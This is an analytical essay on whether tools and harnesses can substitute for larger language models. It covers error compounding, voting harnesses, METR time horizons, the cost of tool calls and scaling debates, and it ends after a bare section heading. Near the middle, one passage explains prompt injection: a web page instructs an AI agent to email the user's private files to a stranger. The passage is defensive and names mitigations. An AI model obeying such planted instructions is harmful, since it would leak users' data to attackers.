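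Connections between subjects are the hardest case for a small model, because it often has to suspect a connection before it can search for it. Someone studying how rumours spread, for example, may be able to use the equations for epidemics. A search engine that matches by meaning might suggest those equations if someone has written about both subjects. Otherwise it will mostly return more pages about rumours, because the useful page doesn't resemble the question. A large model has both subjects in its weights and may connect them without searching.

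There is little direct evidence on how often this matters. A good test would be to train two models of the same size on the same reasoning exercises, train only one of them on broad factual text as well, and give both the same search engine. If the model with less knowledge did as well as the other on problems that draw on several distant fields, the case for a cognitive core would be much stronger.

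## Do tools make a system reliable, and at what cost?

Most tests of tool use count how many separate questions a model gets right. A long job is harder because every step has to be right in the same attempt, so a model can score well on average and still almost never complete one correctly.

### How errors compound

Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p, failures are independent of one another, and nobody corrects a mistake. Then

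chance of completing the task = pⁿ.

With 50 steps at 98% each, the chance of getting every step right is only 36%. Suppose 40 of the steps are routine calculations and lookups that a tool could take over, and the other ten are judgements, such as deciding which records matter.

| Success on each of 40 routine steps | Success on each of ten judgements | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 98% (no tools) | 98% | 36% |
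| 99.9% | 98% | 79% |
| 100% | 98% | 82% |
| 99% | 98% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 87% |

Good tools more than double the success rate, to 79%, but even perfect tools could not raise it above 82%, because the model gets all ten judgements right only that often. Halving the error rate on those judgements would add about 8 points to the 79%, compared with about 3 points for eliminating all remaining errors in the 40 tool steps.

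A calculator makes no arithmetic mistakes, but in each tool step the model still has to choose the tool, write the call and read the result. If it gets one tool step in a hundred wrong, success on the whole task falls to 55%. In the calculator experiment by Karpas and colleagues, every error came from the model's use of the tool.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a task a model can complete with a given success rate s:

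number of steps ≈ ln s / ln p.

For a success rate of 50%, this gives about 34 steps at 98% accuracy per step, 69 steps at 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. The difference between 99% and 99.9% would hardly show on an ordinary test, but it allows tasks ten times as long. At any given accuracy per step, requiring a success rate of 80% instead of 50% cuts the length of the tasks a model can complete to about a third, and requiring 99% cuts it to about 1/69.

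The steps a real agent takes are not independent, so its reliability can be higher or lower than independence would imply. An agent that reads an error message can go back and fix the step, so one failure need not ruin the task. But a mistake can also make later mistakes more likely.

### Following a plan that is already known

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models carry out a long task that requires no planning or recall of facts. The prompt included a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

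All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns, which implies at most about 95.5% accuracy per turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of levelling off. This is evidence against the replacement claim, because larger models were more reliable even though the prompt supplied all the facts and the whole plan.

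Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with false histories containing a chosen share of errors. The model's accuracy on the hundredth turn fell as that share rose. Language models learn to continue text plausibly, so a history full of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely. Models with more than 200 billion parameters performed well with a long, error-free history, but errors in it still lowered their accuracy.

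Removing the earlier turns from the context did reduce the effect, and a harness can do that for a model of any size. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions a model could do in one turn and still get them all correct at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, managed at most six without reasoning. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would imply about one error in 10,000 additions. Newer models have overtaken all of these.

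A short program could add the numbers without error, however many there are, so this task doesn't require a language model. Sinha and colleagues use it to represent steps that no program can take over. They point out that reasoning is often too fuzzy to turn into a tool, and that a model must also carry out a plan reliably to call the right tools in the right order.

### A million steps without an error

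If models cannot avoid occasional mistakes, another approach is to catch each mistake before the next step. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, did this with the Tower of Hanoi, the disk puzzle that Apple's researchers had used. They chose 20 disks, which take 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model without extended reasoning, and worked as follows:

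1. Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move.
2. The model writes the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The harness throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, because the model has often become confused in such cases.
4. The harness keeps asking until one answer has three more votes than any other. The winning position goes into the next prompt.

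If p is the chance that a single answer is right, and all the wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ),

where k is the required lead in votes. Suppose a model makes one mistake in 1,000 moves. Without voting, it has practically no chance of finishing a million moves. A lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a billion, which gives a 99.9% chance of finishing without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

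MAKER used a harness and a small model to solve the puzzle without error, which no large model had done alone. Stronger reasoning models were not much more accurate on single moves, so the cheaper model was the better choice.

The voting depends on errors being independent, but they were partly correlated. One move took 18 rounds of voting, and the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than expected by chance. Discarding long and badly formatted answers reduced this problem. Voting also has to happen at every step. If each call covers many moves, two copies of the model rarely produce the same complete sequence, and the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call. Sinha and colleagues found only marginal improvements from majority voting on whole turns containing many steps.

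The puzzle also has a much cheaper solution:

```python
def hanoi(n, source, spare, target):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, source, target, spare)
        print(n, source, target)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, source, target)

hanoi(20, 0, 1, 2)
```

This program prints all 1,048,575 moves within seconds on an ordinary computer, while MAKER needed more than 3 million answers from a language model. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that code solves the puzzle, and say they chose it to study how far models can carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent with an interpreter can replace the million steps with a single decision to write the program.

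Voting is more useful where no such program exists, but the task must still divide into small steps whose answers the harness can compare. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. Debugging a large program is different because the programmer has to see the result of one step before knowing what the next should be.

### How long a task current systems can finish

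METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete in more realistic work. It introduced this measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first times skilled people on each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then has an agent attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the human time. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths, in human time, at which the curve crosses those success rates. The agents have tools, so the horizons measure models and tools together.

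METR put GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to figures in tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. The ratio is about 5.5, whereas independent errors at a constant rate would give about 3.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests why. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If errors were random, nearly all these tasks would have had mixed results. The tasks it always failed evidently required something it lacked, so retrying did not help. A new tool might supply missing information or calculation, but not judgement.

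Horizons have grown quickly since then. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's collection had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. Blockchain News reports an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for that model, more than seven times GPT-5's.

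Other researchers have checked these estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that changing the assumptions about how long tasks take people hardly affected the horizons' growth rate, but could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. A small improvement in a model can therefore lengthen its horizon a great deal within that range, which includes GPT-5's 80% horizon.

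Even 80% reliability is too low for many jobs, such as payroll, where it would mean failing one month in five. But METR does not publish 99% horizons, because they are much harder to measure. METR (2026) estimated that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of design mistakes, a perfect model would score 98% and appear to have a 99% horizon of zero. Assuming a constant error rate, a 12-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to about 10 minutes at 99%. The steeper drop in GPT-5's results suggests the true figure could be lower.

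### Tools that check the work

Tools can calculate for a model, and some can also find its mistakes. A compiler, which translates a program into instructions a computer can run, rejects code that breaks the language's rules. A test runs the program on an example and compares the result with the right answer. A proof checker accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the axioms and from results already proved.

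These tools can make a model much more likely to complete a long task correctly. Suppose a proof has 1,000 parts and a model has only a 10% chance of proving each part on a given attempt. Its chance of getting all of them right the first time is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. With a proof checker, the model can keep trying each part until the checker accepts it, which takes ten attempts on average, or about 10,000 for the whole proof. The failed attempts take time and computing, but the checker keeps their mistakes out of the finished proof.

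A proof checker also lets many agents work on one proof at once, since each can rely on the others' accepted results without reading their reasoning. But the checker can only reject bad proofs, so a model too weak to find a valid argument for some part would keep failing, however many attempts it had.

Even a proof checker cannot verify that the formal statement means what people intended. If a definition is wrong, the checker may accept a valid proof of a different theorem, so people still have to read the definitions and the final statement. Compilers and tests guarantee less. A program can compile and still do the wrong thing, and tests cover only the cases that someone thought of.

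An imperfect check can still help a lot. If a check caught half the mistakes in the ten judgements of the earlier 50-step task, and the model retried each of those judgements once, the chance of success on the whole task would rise from 79% to about 87%. This assumes that the second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first and that the check raises no false alarms. Halving the error rate on the judgements themselves would have nearly the same effect.

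### Why most work has no such checker

A program can check an answer only if someone can state in advance what makes it right. For a legal brief, software can confirm that the cited cases exist and that the quotations match, but not that the argument will persuade a judge. For a new research direction, the evidence may take years to arrive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the lack of a checker also makes training harder, because reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the answers. Models therefore get less practice at these tasks and have less help catching mistakes.

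METR's latest results, from November 2026, fit this account. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the collection. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. Models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

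METR's main collection consists of self-contained tasks that a program can mark. METR says that most jobs are messier, depend on other people and lack such a clear measure of success, and that agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimated METR horizons with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the estimated METR horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the METR estimates from the models' scores on other benchmarks, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

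### What tool calls cost

A call to a calculator can replace thousands of tokens of written working, but an agent that makes many calls also adds computation in less obvious ways. A language model first processes all the existing text in parallel and stores the intermediate results in a cache. It then writes new tokens one at a time, using the cache for each. While a tool is running, the server may discard the cache to make room for other users, and the model then has to process the whole context again before it can continue. The tool's result also makes the context longer, so every later token takes longer to write.

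Su, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, combined these costs into one measure, prefill token equivalents (PTE), which expresses all the work as a number of input tokens:

PTE = the sum, over all turns, of L + γ × L × W.

L is the number of tokens in the context at the start of a turn, and W is the number of tokens the model writes in that turn. The constant γ depends on the model and the hardware, and is 0.002 for Qwen3-32B on an Nvidia H100 processor. The formula assumes that the server discards the cache at every call.

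Suppose Qwen3-32B starts with 2,000 tokens of context, makes four tool calls and then answers, writing 200 tokens at each of these five steps. If each tool returns 3,000 tokens, the total is 58,800 PTE. If the harness trims each result to 300 tokens, the total falls to 21,000 PTE. The model writes 1,000 tokens in both cases, so counting only those tokens would not show the difference.

Su and colleagues tested the measure with DeepSeek-V3.2 on a busy server. The measure had a correlation of 0.93 with the time the model took, compared with −0.38 for the number of tokens written. These times exclude running the tools and connecting over the network, so a user would wait longer.

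They then ran 13 open models on mathematics problems and factual questions. On the 2024 AIME competition, Tongyi DeepResearch, a model trained for web research, scored 60.0% at about 15 times the cost of Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which scored 76.7%. They identified four wasteful patterns and measured how three of them affected cost. The figures for each pattern come from the model and test where it was most distinct, so they do not show how common the pattern is in general.

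| Pattern | Model and test | Share of attempts | Cost compared with other attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out the answer, then using a tool to confirm it | Qwen3-235B-Instruct, MATH500 | 81% | 1.77 times |
| Switching between search and code | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, WebInstruct-Verified | 59% | 2.42 times |
| Calling a tool without knowing how to use it properly | Qwen2.5-72B, AIME 2024 | 33% | 2.15 times |
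| Writing calls in the wrong format | Tongyi DeepResearch, SimpleQA | 100% | No comparison possible |

The first pattern is only partly waste. Checking a right answer gains nothing, but the answer isn't known to be right until it is checked, and such checks are one of the main ways that tools improve reliability. Whether they are worth 77% more computation depends on how often they catch mistakes and how serious those mistakes would have been.

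Attempts that ended in a wrong answer generally cost more than successful ones, often because the model kept calling tools after unhelpful results. Su and colleagues do not claim that the extra calls caused the errors. After they controlled for problem difficulty, the correlation between cost and accuracy was only −0.04, so an expensive attempt is a very weak sign of a wrong answer.

### When tools make answers worse

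Soni found that unnecessary tool calls were common in the Llama models. These calls mostly waste time and money, but giving a model a tool can also lower its accuracy. Su and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models tended to do worse on competition mathematics with Python than without it. The models often wrote a program that calculated the answer but didn't print it, so the interpreter returned nothing.

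Specialised training can make a model fragile in another way. Tongyi DeepResearch had learned to call a tool named "search", and its calls failed when the harness named the tool "google_search_tool". It answered 4.8% of SimpleQA questions correctly, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small general-purpose model, answered 70.1%. This is a practical risk for small models trained to match large ones at a single job, because an update to a tool may break them even if the tool still does the same thing.

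Specialised tools do not always help either. *InfoMosaic-Bench* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 621 questions that require combining several sources. GPT-5 scored 38.2% overall with web search and 38.6% with specialised tools, but the results varied by subject.

| Subject | GPT-5 with web search | GPT-5 with specialised tools |
|---|---|---|
| Maps | 32.6% | 40.0% |
| Video | 36.0% | 46.0% |
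| Medicine and biology | 53.1% | 43.4% |
| Finance | 41.0% | about 30% |
| Several subjects combined | 41.8% | 39.8% |

The specialised tools helped most where they supplied information that web pages rarely contain, such as distances and video details. For questions on a single subject, these tools replaced web search, so the lower scores in medicine and finance do not show that adding tools does harm. Only questions combining several subjects came with every tool, and the score on those fell by 2 points. Each subject had only 83 to 135 questions, so chance could account for many of these differences.

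Adding tools makes more tasks possible, but it also gives the model more chances to make mistakes. Du and colleagues found that models chose the wrong tool more often when they had more tools, and filled in calls wrongly more often when the tools needed more settings. In tests with GLM-4.5, accuracy stopped improving after about eight calls, and further calls sometimes lowered it by adding repetitive information.

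A tool can also work correctly and return false information. Random search results lowered the scores of two small models in Bellam's study, and the models that Ponkshe and colleagues trained to search were more easily misled by altered passages. Taking a vote among copies of a model offers little protection, because every copy may read the same false page.

Hostile text is more dangerous than a random error. A harness gives the model web pages as text in the same context as the user's request, so someone can write a page that tells any AI agent reading it to email the user's private files to a stranger. This attack is called prompt injection. A model without tools could not send the files even if it followed the instruction, but an agent with access to email could. The attacker can also try many wordings and keep the one that works, so a low failure rate on ordinary pages is weak evidence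 that an agent will resist an attack. A harness can limit the damage by withholding tools that a task does not need and by asking the user before it sends, buys or deletes anything, though each request gives some of the work back to the user.

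## Does the history of AI count against relying on tools?

Tools help current models, but the history of AI gives some reason to doubt that the benefit will last. Researchers have repeatedly improved systems by building in human knowledge, and simpler methods with far more computing power have then overtaken those systems. If tools follow this pattern, their advantage is temporary, and developers would do better to put their effort into larger models.

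### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that use more computation have won in the long run because computing keeps getting cheaper. In chess, programs that encoded human understanding of the game lost out to deep search on special hardware, which beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Much the same happened in Go 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, methods based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods, and then to deep learning. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and other hand-chosen features.

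Sutton finds the same sequence each time. Built-in knowledge helps at first, then progress stalls, and the breakthrough comes from search or learning on a larger scale. Experiments in which a tool raises a model's score therefore don't refute the objection, because Sutton expects an early gain.

Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) made a related case after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The hypothesis is that intelligence emerges when simple neural units and learning algorithms are applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to.

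If Gwern's explanation of how networks learn arithmetic is right, a calculator only gives a model an ability that a larger one would learn by itself. A network can memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of addition, so it memorises first. But text from the internet contains more sums than it could memorise, so with enough data and parameters, the simplest way to predict them all is to learn addition.

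This has proved partly right. Newer models have learned the methods of arithmetic, but they still use more computation than a calculator and make more errors.

### Are programs a kind of built-in knowledge?

Marc Brooker, a database engineer at Amazon Web Services, replied to the objection in *LLMs as Parts of Systems* (August 2025). He points out that Sutton warned against building people's ideas of how they think into AI systems. A program is another way of using a computer, and Sutton never implied that running one is worse than using a neural network for the same job.

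Brooker's example is a model that cannot reliably count the letter r in a word but can write a line of Python that does. A better model could count the letters without the program, but would use about a million times as much compute per word. That saving depends on reusing the program, because if the model rewrites it for every word, generating the few dozen tokens of code takes nearly all the compute.

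Brooker also describes an Amazon product that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's rules. A language model extracts the rules from documents and the factual claims from an answer, and a logic solver tests whether the claims are consistent with the rules. Brooker concedes that such solvers rely partly on human rules of thumb about where to search first, and that more computation might find better ones.

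Chess supports Brooker's reading. People wrote the search program that beat Kasparov, and Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that scale. Today's best chess program, Stockfish, combines a neural network with a tree of allowable moves, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). But Sutton says in the same article that adding a symbolic, "more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

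How far Sutton's argument applies depends on what the tool contains. Sutton warns against projects like Cyc, which began in 1984. Its staff have written more than 25 million common-sense statements, such as that people love their children. Many of these statements have exceptions. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, calls turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea". A Python interpreter contains no theory of how the world works, and a model can use it to run a search or train another neural network.

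Other systems fall in between. Jiayuan Mao, a robotics researcher, used a neural network to recognise objects and a symbolic program to answer questions about how they were arranged. A neural network alone needed 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy. The combined system needed a tenth as many, and it reached 92% with a hundredth as many. But Sutton expects this kind of early advantage to disappear once data and computing are cheap enough.

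### Harnesses that the next model makes obsolete

Sutton's argument has more force against harnesses, because they often contain their developers' assumptions about what a model cannot do. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long jobs too early as it neared its context limit, so engineers made the harness clear the context and start afresh. The next model they used, Opus 4.5, did not do this, so the resets were no longer needed.

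Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that engineers removed over 80% of the long standing instructions for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, for use with newer models, with no measurable loss on coding tests. One old rule limited code comments to a single short line. The new instruction is to match the surrounding code, which leaves the decision to the model.

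General-purpose tools have lasted better. In late 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on a set of SWE-bench tasks with only a text editor and bash, a program for running typed commands. Claude Code still relies on both. Newer models also get more out of the same setup. With a harness that let each model summarise its earlier work, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% on BrowseComp, Opus 4.5 scored 68% and Opus 4.6 scored 84%. These gains came from the models rather than from new tools, though they may owe more to training than to scale.

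Some parts of a harness remain useful even with better models. An engineer at Anthropic built one that writes whole applications, with one agent to plan, one to write the code and one to test the result. Opus 4.6 could work for more than two hours without the short stages that Opus 4.5 had needed. The planner was still useful, because without it the model attempted a simpler application. The tester caught serious gaps in a music program, such as clips that users could not move, but it had become unnecessary on easier jobs. The engineer concluded that better models change which harnesses are useful without reducing the number of useful ones.

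Developers can also automate the design of the harness. *Meta-Harness* describes a general-purpose coding agent that reads the records of earlier attempts, works out what went wrong and rewrites the harness. The resulting harnesses beat the best hand-built ones in text classification, mathematics and coding. This approach follows Sutton's advice about search, but the finished system still uses a harness.

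A harness can also give a model more autonomy than it can handle. In spring 2023, AutoGPT and BabyAGI gave language models full control of long projects. Latent Space's history of harnesses calls this "premature autonomy" because the models were too brittle for it.

### Have tools vindicated symbolic AI?

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus draws the opposite conclusion from the success of tools. He has argued for decades for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules, code and databases. *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (Marcus, 2025) says that a language model that runs Python is a neural network using a symbolic system, so leading developers have now adopted this approach without admitting it.

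Marcus's main evidence is a graph that xAI showed when it launched Grok 4. Without tools, scores on Humanity's Last Exam were levelling off as training compute rose, but tools improved them greatly. Marcus infers that many recent gains come from tools and that huge investments in computing are probably based on a mistaken idea of what drives progress.

Marcus has a good case against researchers who rejected any role for symbols. In 2018, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared combining them with symbolic systems to attaching electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. Leading models now routinely run code, which is symbolic. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus also argue against the idea that "scaling is all you need". But scale can be necessary without being sufficient, so the usefulness of tools does not show that developers could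 stop scaling.

The levelling-off that Marcus saw in July 2025 also did not last. By September 2026, the best scores without tools on the same exam had passed 60%. Tools can't explain that progress, though better training may have contributed as much to it as scale did.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o3 and the smaller o4-mini to decide when and how to use tools, according to its announcement of the models (OpenAI, 2025). It also says that o3's development involved ten times more training compute for reinforcement learning. This account contradicts Marcus, who also writes that OpenAI built tool use into its models instead of having them learn it. People wrote the Python interpreter, but the models learned when to call it and what programs to run, which is closer to the approach Sutton recommends than to Cyc.

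Marcus accepts part of this point. He says the code still comes from a neural network that depends heavily on similarity to its training examples, so its programs for unfamiliar problems are often faulty. He also says that knowing which tool to use, and when, is likely to be an obstacle to further progress.

The same announcement contains a small piece of evidence for replacement. With Python, o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025, while the larger o3 scored 98.4%. Both models had the same tool, so this comparison is fairer than most. But the difference is about a third of one problem out of 30, and neither model had much room to improve. OpenAI also says a computer makes this exam considerably easier.

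### What developers' spending shows

If tools could replace scale, developers would seem to have little reason to keep buying so much computing power. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in future commitments in November 2026, of which $213.8 billion is conditional or can be cancelled. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amended filing soon raised the total. Most of the money is for computing and supporting infrastructure. About $71 billion is due within a year of September 2026, and about half the total is due after 2030.

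OpenAI's chief executive has called a tiny model with every tool the ideal, but the company has still spent heavily on training. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) cites leaked accounts that suggest a cost of roughly $10 billion.

These sums are weaker evidence than they look, because developers also use computing to answer customers' requests and run experiments, and Anthropic's total does not separate these purposes from training larger models. Making models cheaper to run with tools could even increase the need for computing. If tools cut the computing for each task to a tenth, and customers then ran 20 times as many tasks, the company would need twice as much computing to serve them.

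Anthropic also must reserve capacity years before it knows how many customers it will have. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that too little capacity would send customers to competitors, while too much could leave the company unable to pay. The commitments therefore reflect a forecast of demand as well as a belief about how models improve, and either could be wrong.

Competition is another reason to build larger models. If tools let a small model match last year's best, a rival can give the same tools to a larger model and sell a better system. As long as customers pay extra for it, developers will keep building large models, even if tools have greatly reduced the scale needed for any particular job.

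The size of individual models is more direct evidence than total spending. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, 2026). Amazon's new model Ergo, designed for long tasks with tools, has 1.1 trillion (Slashdot, *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'*, 2026). Both companies could have connected a much smaller model to the same tools, but they evidently expected the extra parameters to be worth the cost.

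### The best system and the cheapest adequate one

Much of this dispute comes from confusing the goal of building the most capable system anyone can afford with the goal of reaching a fixed level of performance as cheaply as possible. Sutton's examples concern the first goal, since chess researchers wanted the strongest player. Brooker's letter-counting program concerns the second, since both methods give the right answer and differ only in cost.

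Ergo shows how different the two goals can be. On Amazon's own coding test, it completes 65.4% of tasks, compared with 85.3% for Claude Opus 5.5, but it costs a tenth as much ($1.41 per task) and runs at 3.5 times the speed, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

Whether Ergo is the better buy depends on what a failure costs. The Rundown AI advises companies to count retries and human review. If each failed task costs a programmer's time worth X dollars, the expected costs per task are

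Ergo: 1.41 + 0.346X

Opus 5.5: 14.10 + 0.147X.

Ergo is cheaper if a failure costs less than about $64, and Opus 5.5 is cheaper if it costs more. With a reliable automatic test, a company could also try Ergo first and pass only the failures to Opus 5.5. That would cost about $6.30 per task on average, assuming the failed tasks cost Opus 5.5 no more than usual, and would succeed at least as often as Opus 5.5 alone.

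The gap between the models varies greatly from test to test. These are some of the scores that Amazon (2026) published:

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public coding test) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| Amazon's coding test | 65.4 | 58.6 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public science test) | 21.3 | 35.7 | 61.2 | 70.2 |
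| Amazon's test of very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

Fable 5.2 scored more than three times as high as Ergo on very long tasks, though DeepSWE results alone would give a buyer no reason to pay for a Claude model. Ergo costs less, but the savings don't help a buyer who needs a task done that Ergo can't finish.

None of this shows that a small model can replace a large one, because Ergo is cheap but not small. Tools probably don't explain its low cost either, since coding agents at every price can run commands and edit files.

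The same caution applies to the short lead that the best closed models have over open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long open-weight models took to reach earlier leading scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi scored 55 on an index of many tests, against 58 for Opus 5.5, and that Kimi's price per token was half that of Opus. A developer's lead may therefore last only a few months, but catching up takes another enormous model.

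Raffel makes a more direct case for smaller models, using an analogy from the programmer Maciej Cegłowski. In the 1960s, people expected airliners to keep getting faster. Supersonic flight turned out to be too expensive and too loud for the time it saved, and most airliners still resemble the Boeing 747. Raffel suspects that language models will also reach a size beyond which further improvement is not worth the cost, and that this size is much smaller than that of today's leading models.

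Raffel describes a programmer who asked Claude Fable to fix a small visual fault in an app. The model built its own system for running the app and taking screenshots, then changed two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with a suitable tool would have done better, though nobody tested this. Raffel also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which would reduce it to a tenth in a little over two years. The estimate covers every kind of improvement, so it does not measure the effect of tools.

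The aircraft analogy works well for recipes and simple bugs, where users would notice little benefit from a better model. It works less well for long or difficult jobs, because a faster aircraft only shortens the same journey, while a more capable model can complete work that a weaker one can't do at all. Sinha and colleagues showed that small gains in accuracy at each step also greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. How many people need such a model depends on what they use it for, since one that is good enough for a cook may not be good enough for a mathematician.

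*Language Models will be Scaffolds* (Zhang, 2026) argues that developers have focused so much on building larger models that they underuse the ones they have. Zhang works on harnesses that let a model write code, run it and call itself on parts of a problem. Zhang does not think scaling is over, and expects future "language models" to include what people now call the harness.

OpenAI's result on ARC-AGI-3, where a new harness nearly tripled a model's score, supports this view. So does an Anthropic experiment in which Opus 4.6 wrote code to filter its tool results before reading them. This raised its BrowseComp score from 45.3% to 61.6% without any change to the model. But writing those filters takes programming skill, so a weaker model might gain less.

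The choice of harness does not always affect ability this much. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 programming tasks. For each model, the success rate differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

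## How do tools change forecasts of the scale needed?

To predict when AI will be able to do some kind of work, forecasters often estimate how much training compute a model would need and when developers will have that much. If tools let a model do the same work with less training compute, the predicted date should be earlier. How much earlier depends on what the forecast already assumes about tools and on whether the tools help with the hardest part of the work.

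### Extrapolating from GPT-3

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave test scores for eight models of different sizes. Finnveden (2020), in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, used them to predict how far more training would raise the scores:

1. Sort the tests into 11 categories, and rescale each score so that random guessing counts as 0 and the highest plausible score as 1.
2. Plot the scores against each model's loss, or prediction error, on unseen text. Plotting them against size would have been misleading, because OpenAI trained all eight models on the same amount of text, which was far more than the small ones needed.
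3. Fit an S-shaped curve to each category and extend it.
4. Use scaling laws, which are formulas relating loss to parameters and data, to find the cheapest training run that would reach a given loss.

Finnveden judged that near-optimal scores would take at least three orders of magnitude more compute, and that five or six would probably be enough. Counting from GPT-3, five or six orders of magnitude is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Finnveden expected such a model to handle work like customer service and routine research assistance, but probably not most of the work in the economy.

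Scores in most categories improved steadily with scale, but scores on arithmetic and word scrambling (rearranging jumbled letters) stayed flat in the smaller models and then rose suddenly, probably because these narrow tasks become easy once a model has learned the method. A short program can also do both tasks easily, so an interpreter would have helped most in the categories where the extrapolation worked worst. But these are only two of the 11 categories, or 18% of the average. A search engine would have helped with the factual questions, but neither tool would have helped much in categories such as translation or working out what a pronoun refers to.

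Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested this kind of forecast by hiding the results of the larger models and predicting them from the smaller ones. Predictions of overall scores one order of magnitude ahead were off by 6 points on average. Predictions for individual tasks were much less reliable, especially when scores rose steeply. Forecasts five orders of magnitude ahead, or about a single skill, therefore deserve much less confidence.

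### How much of the later progress came from tools

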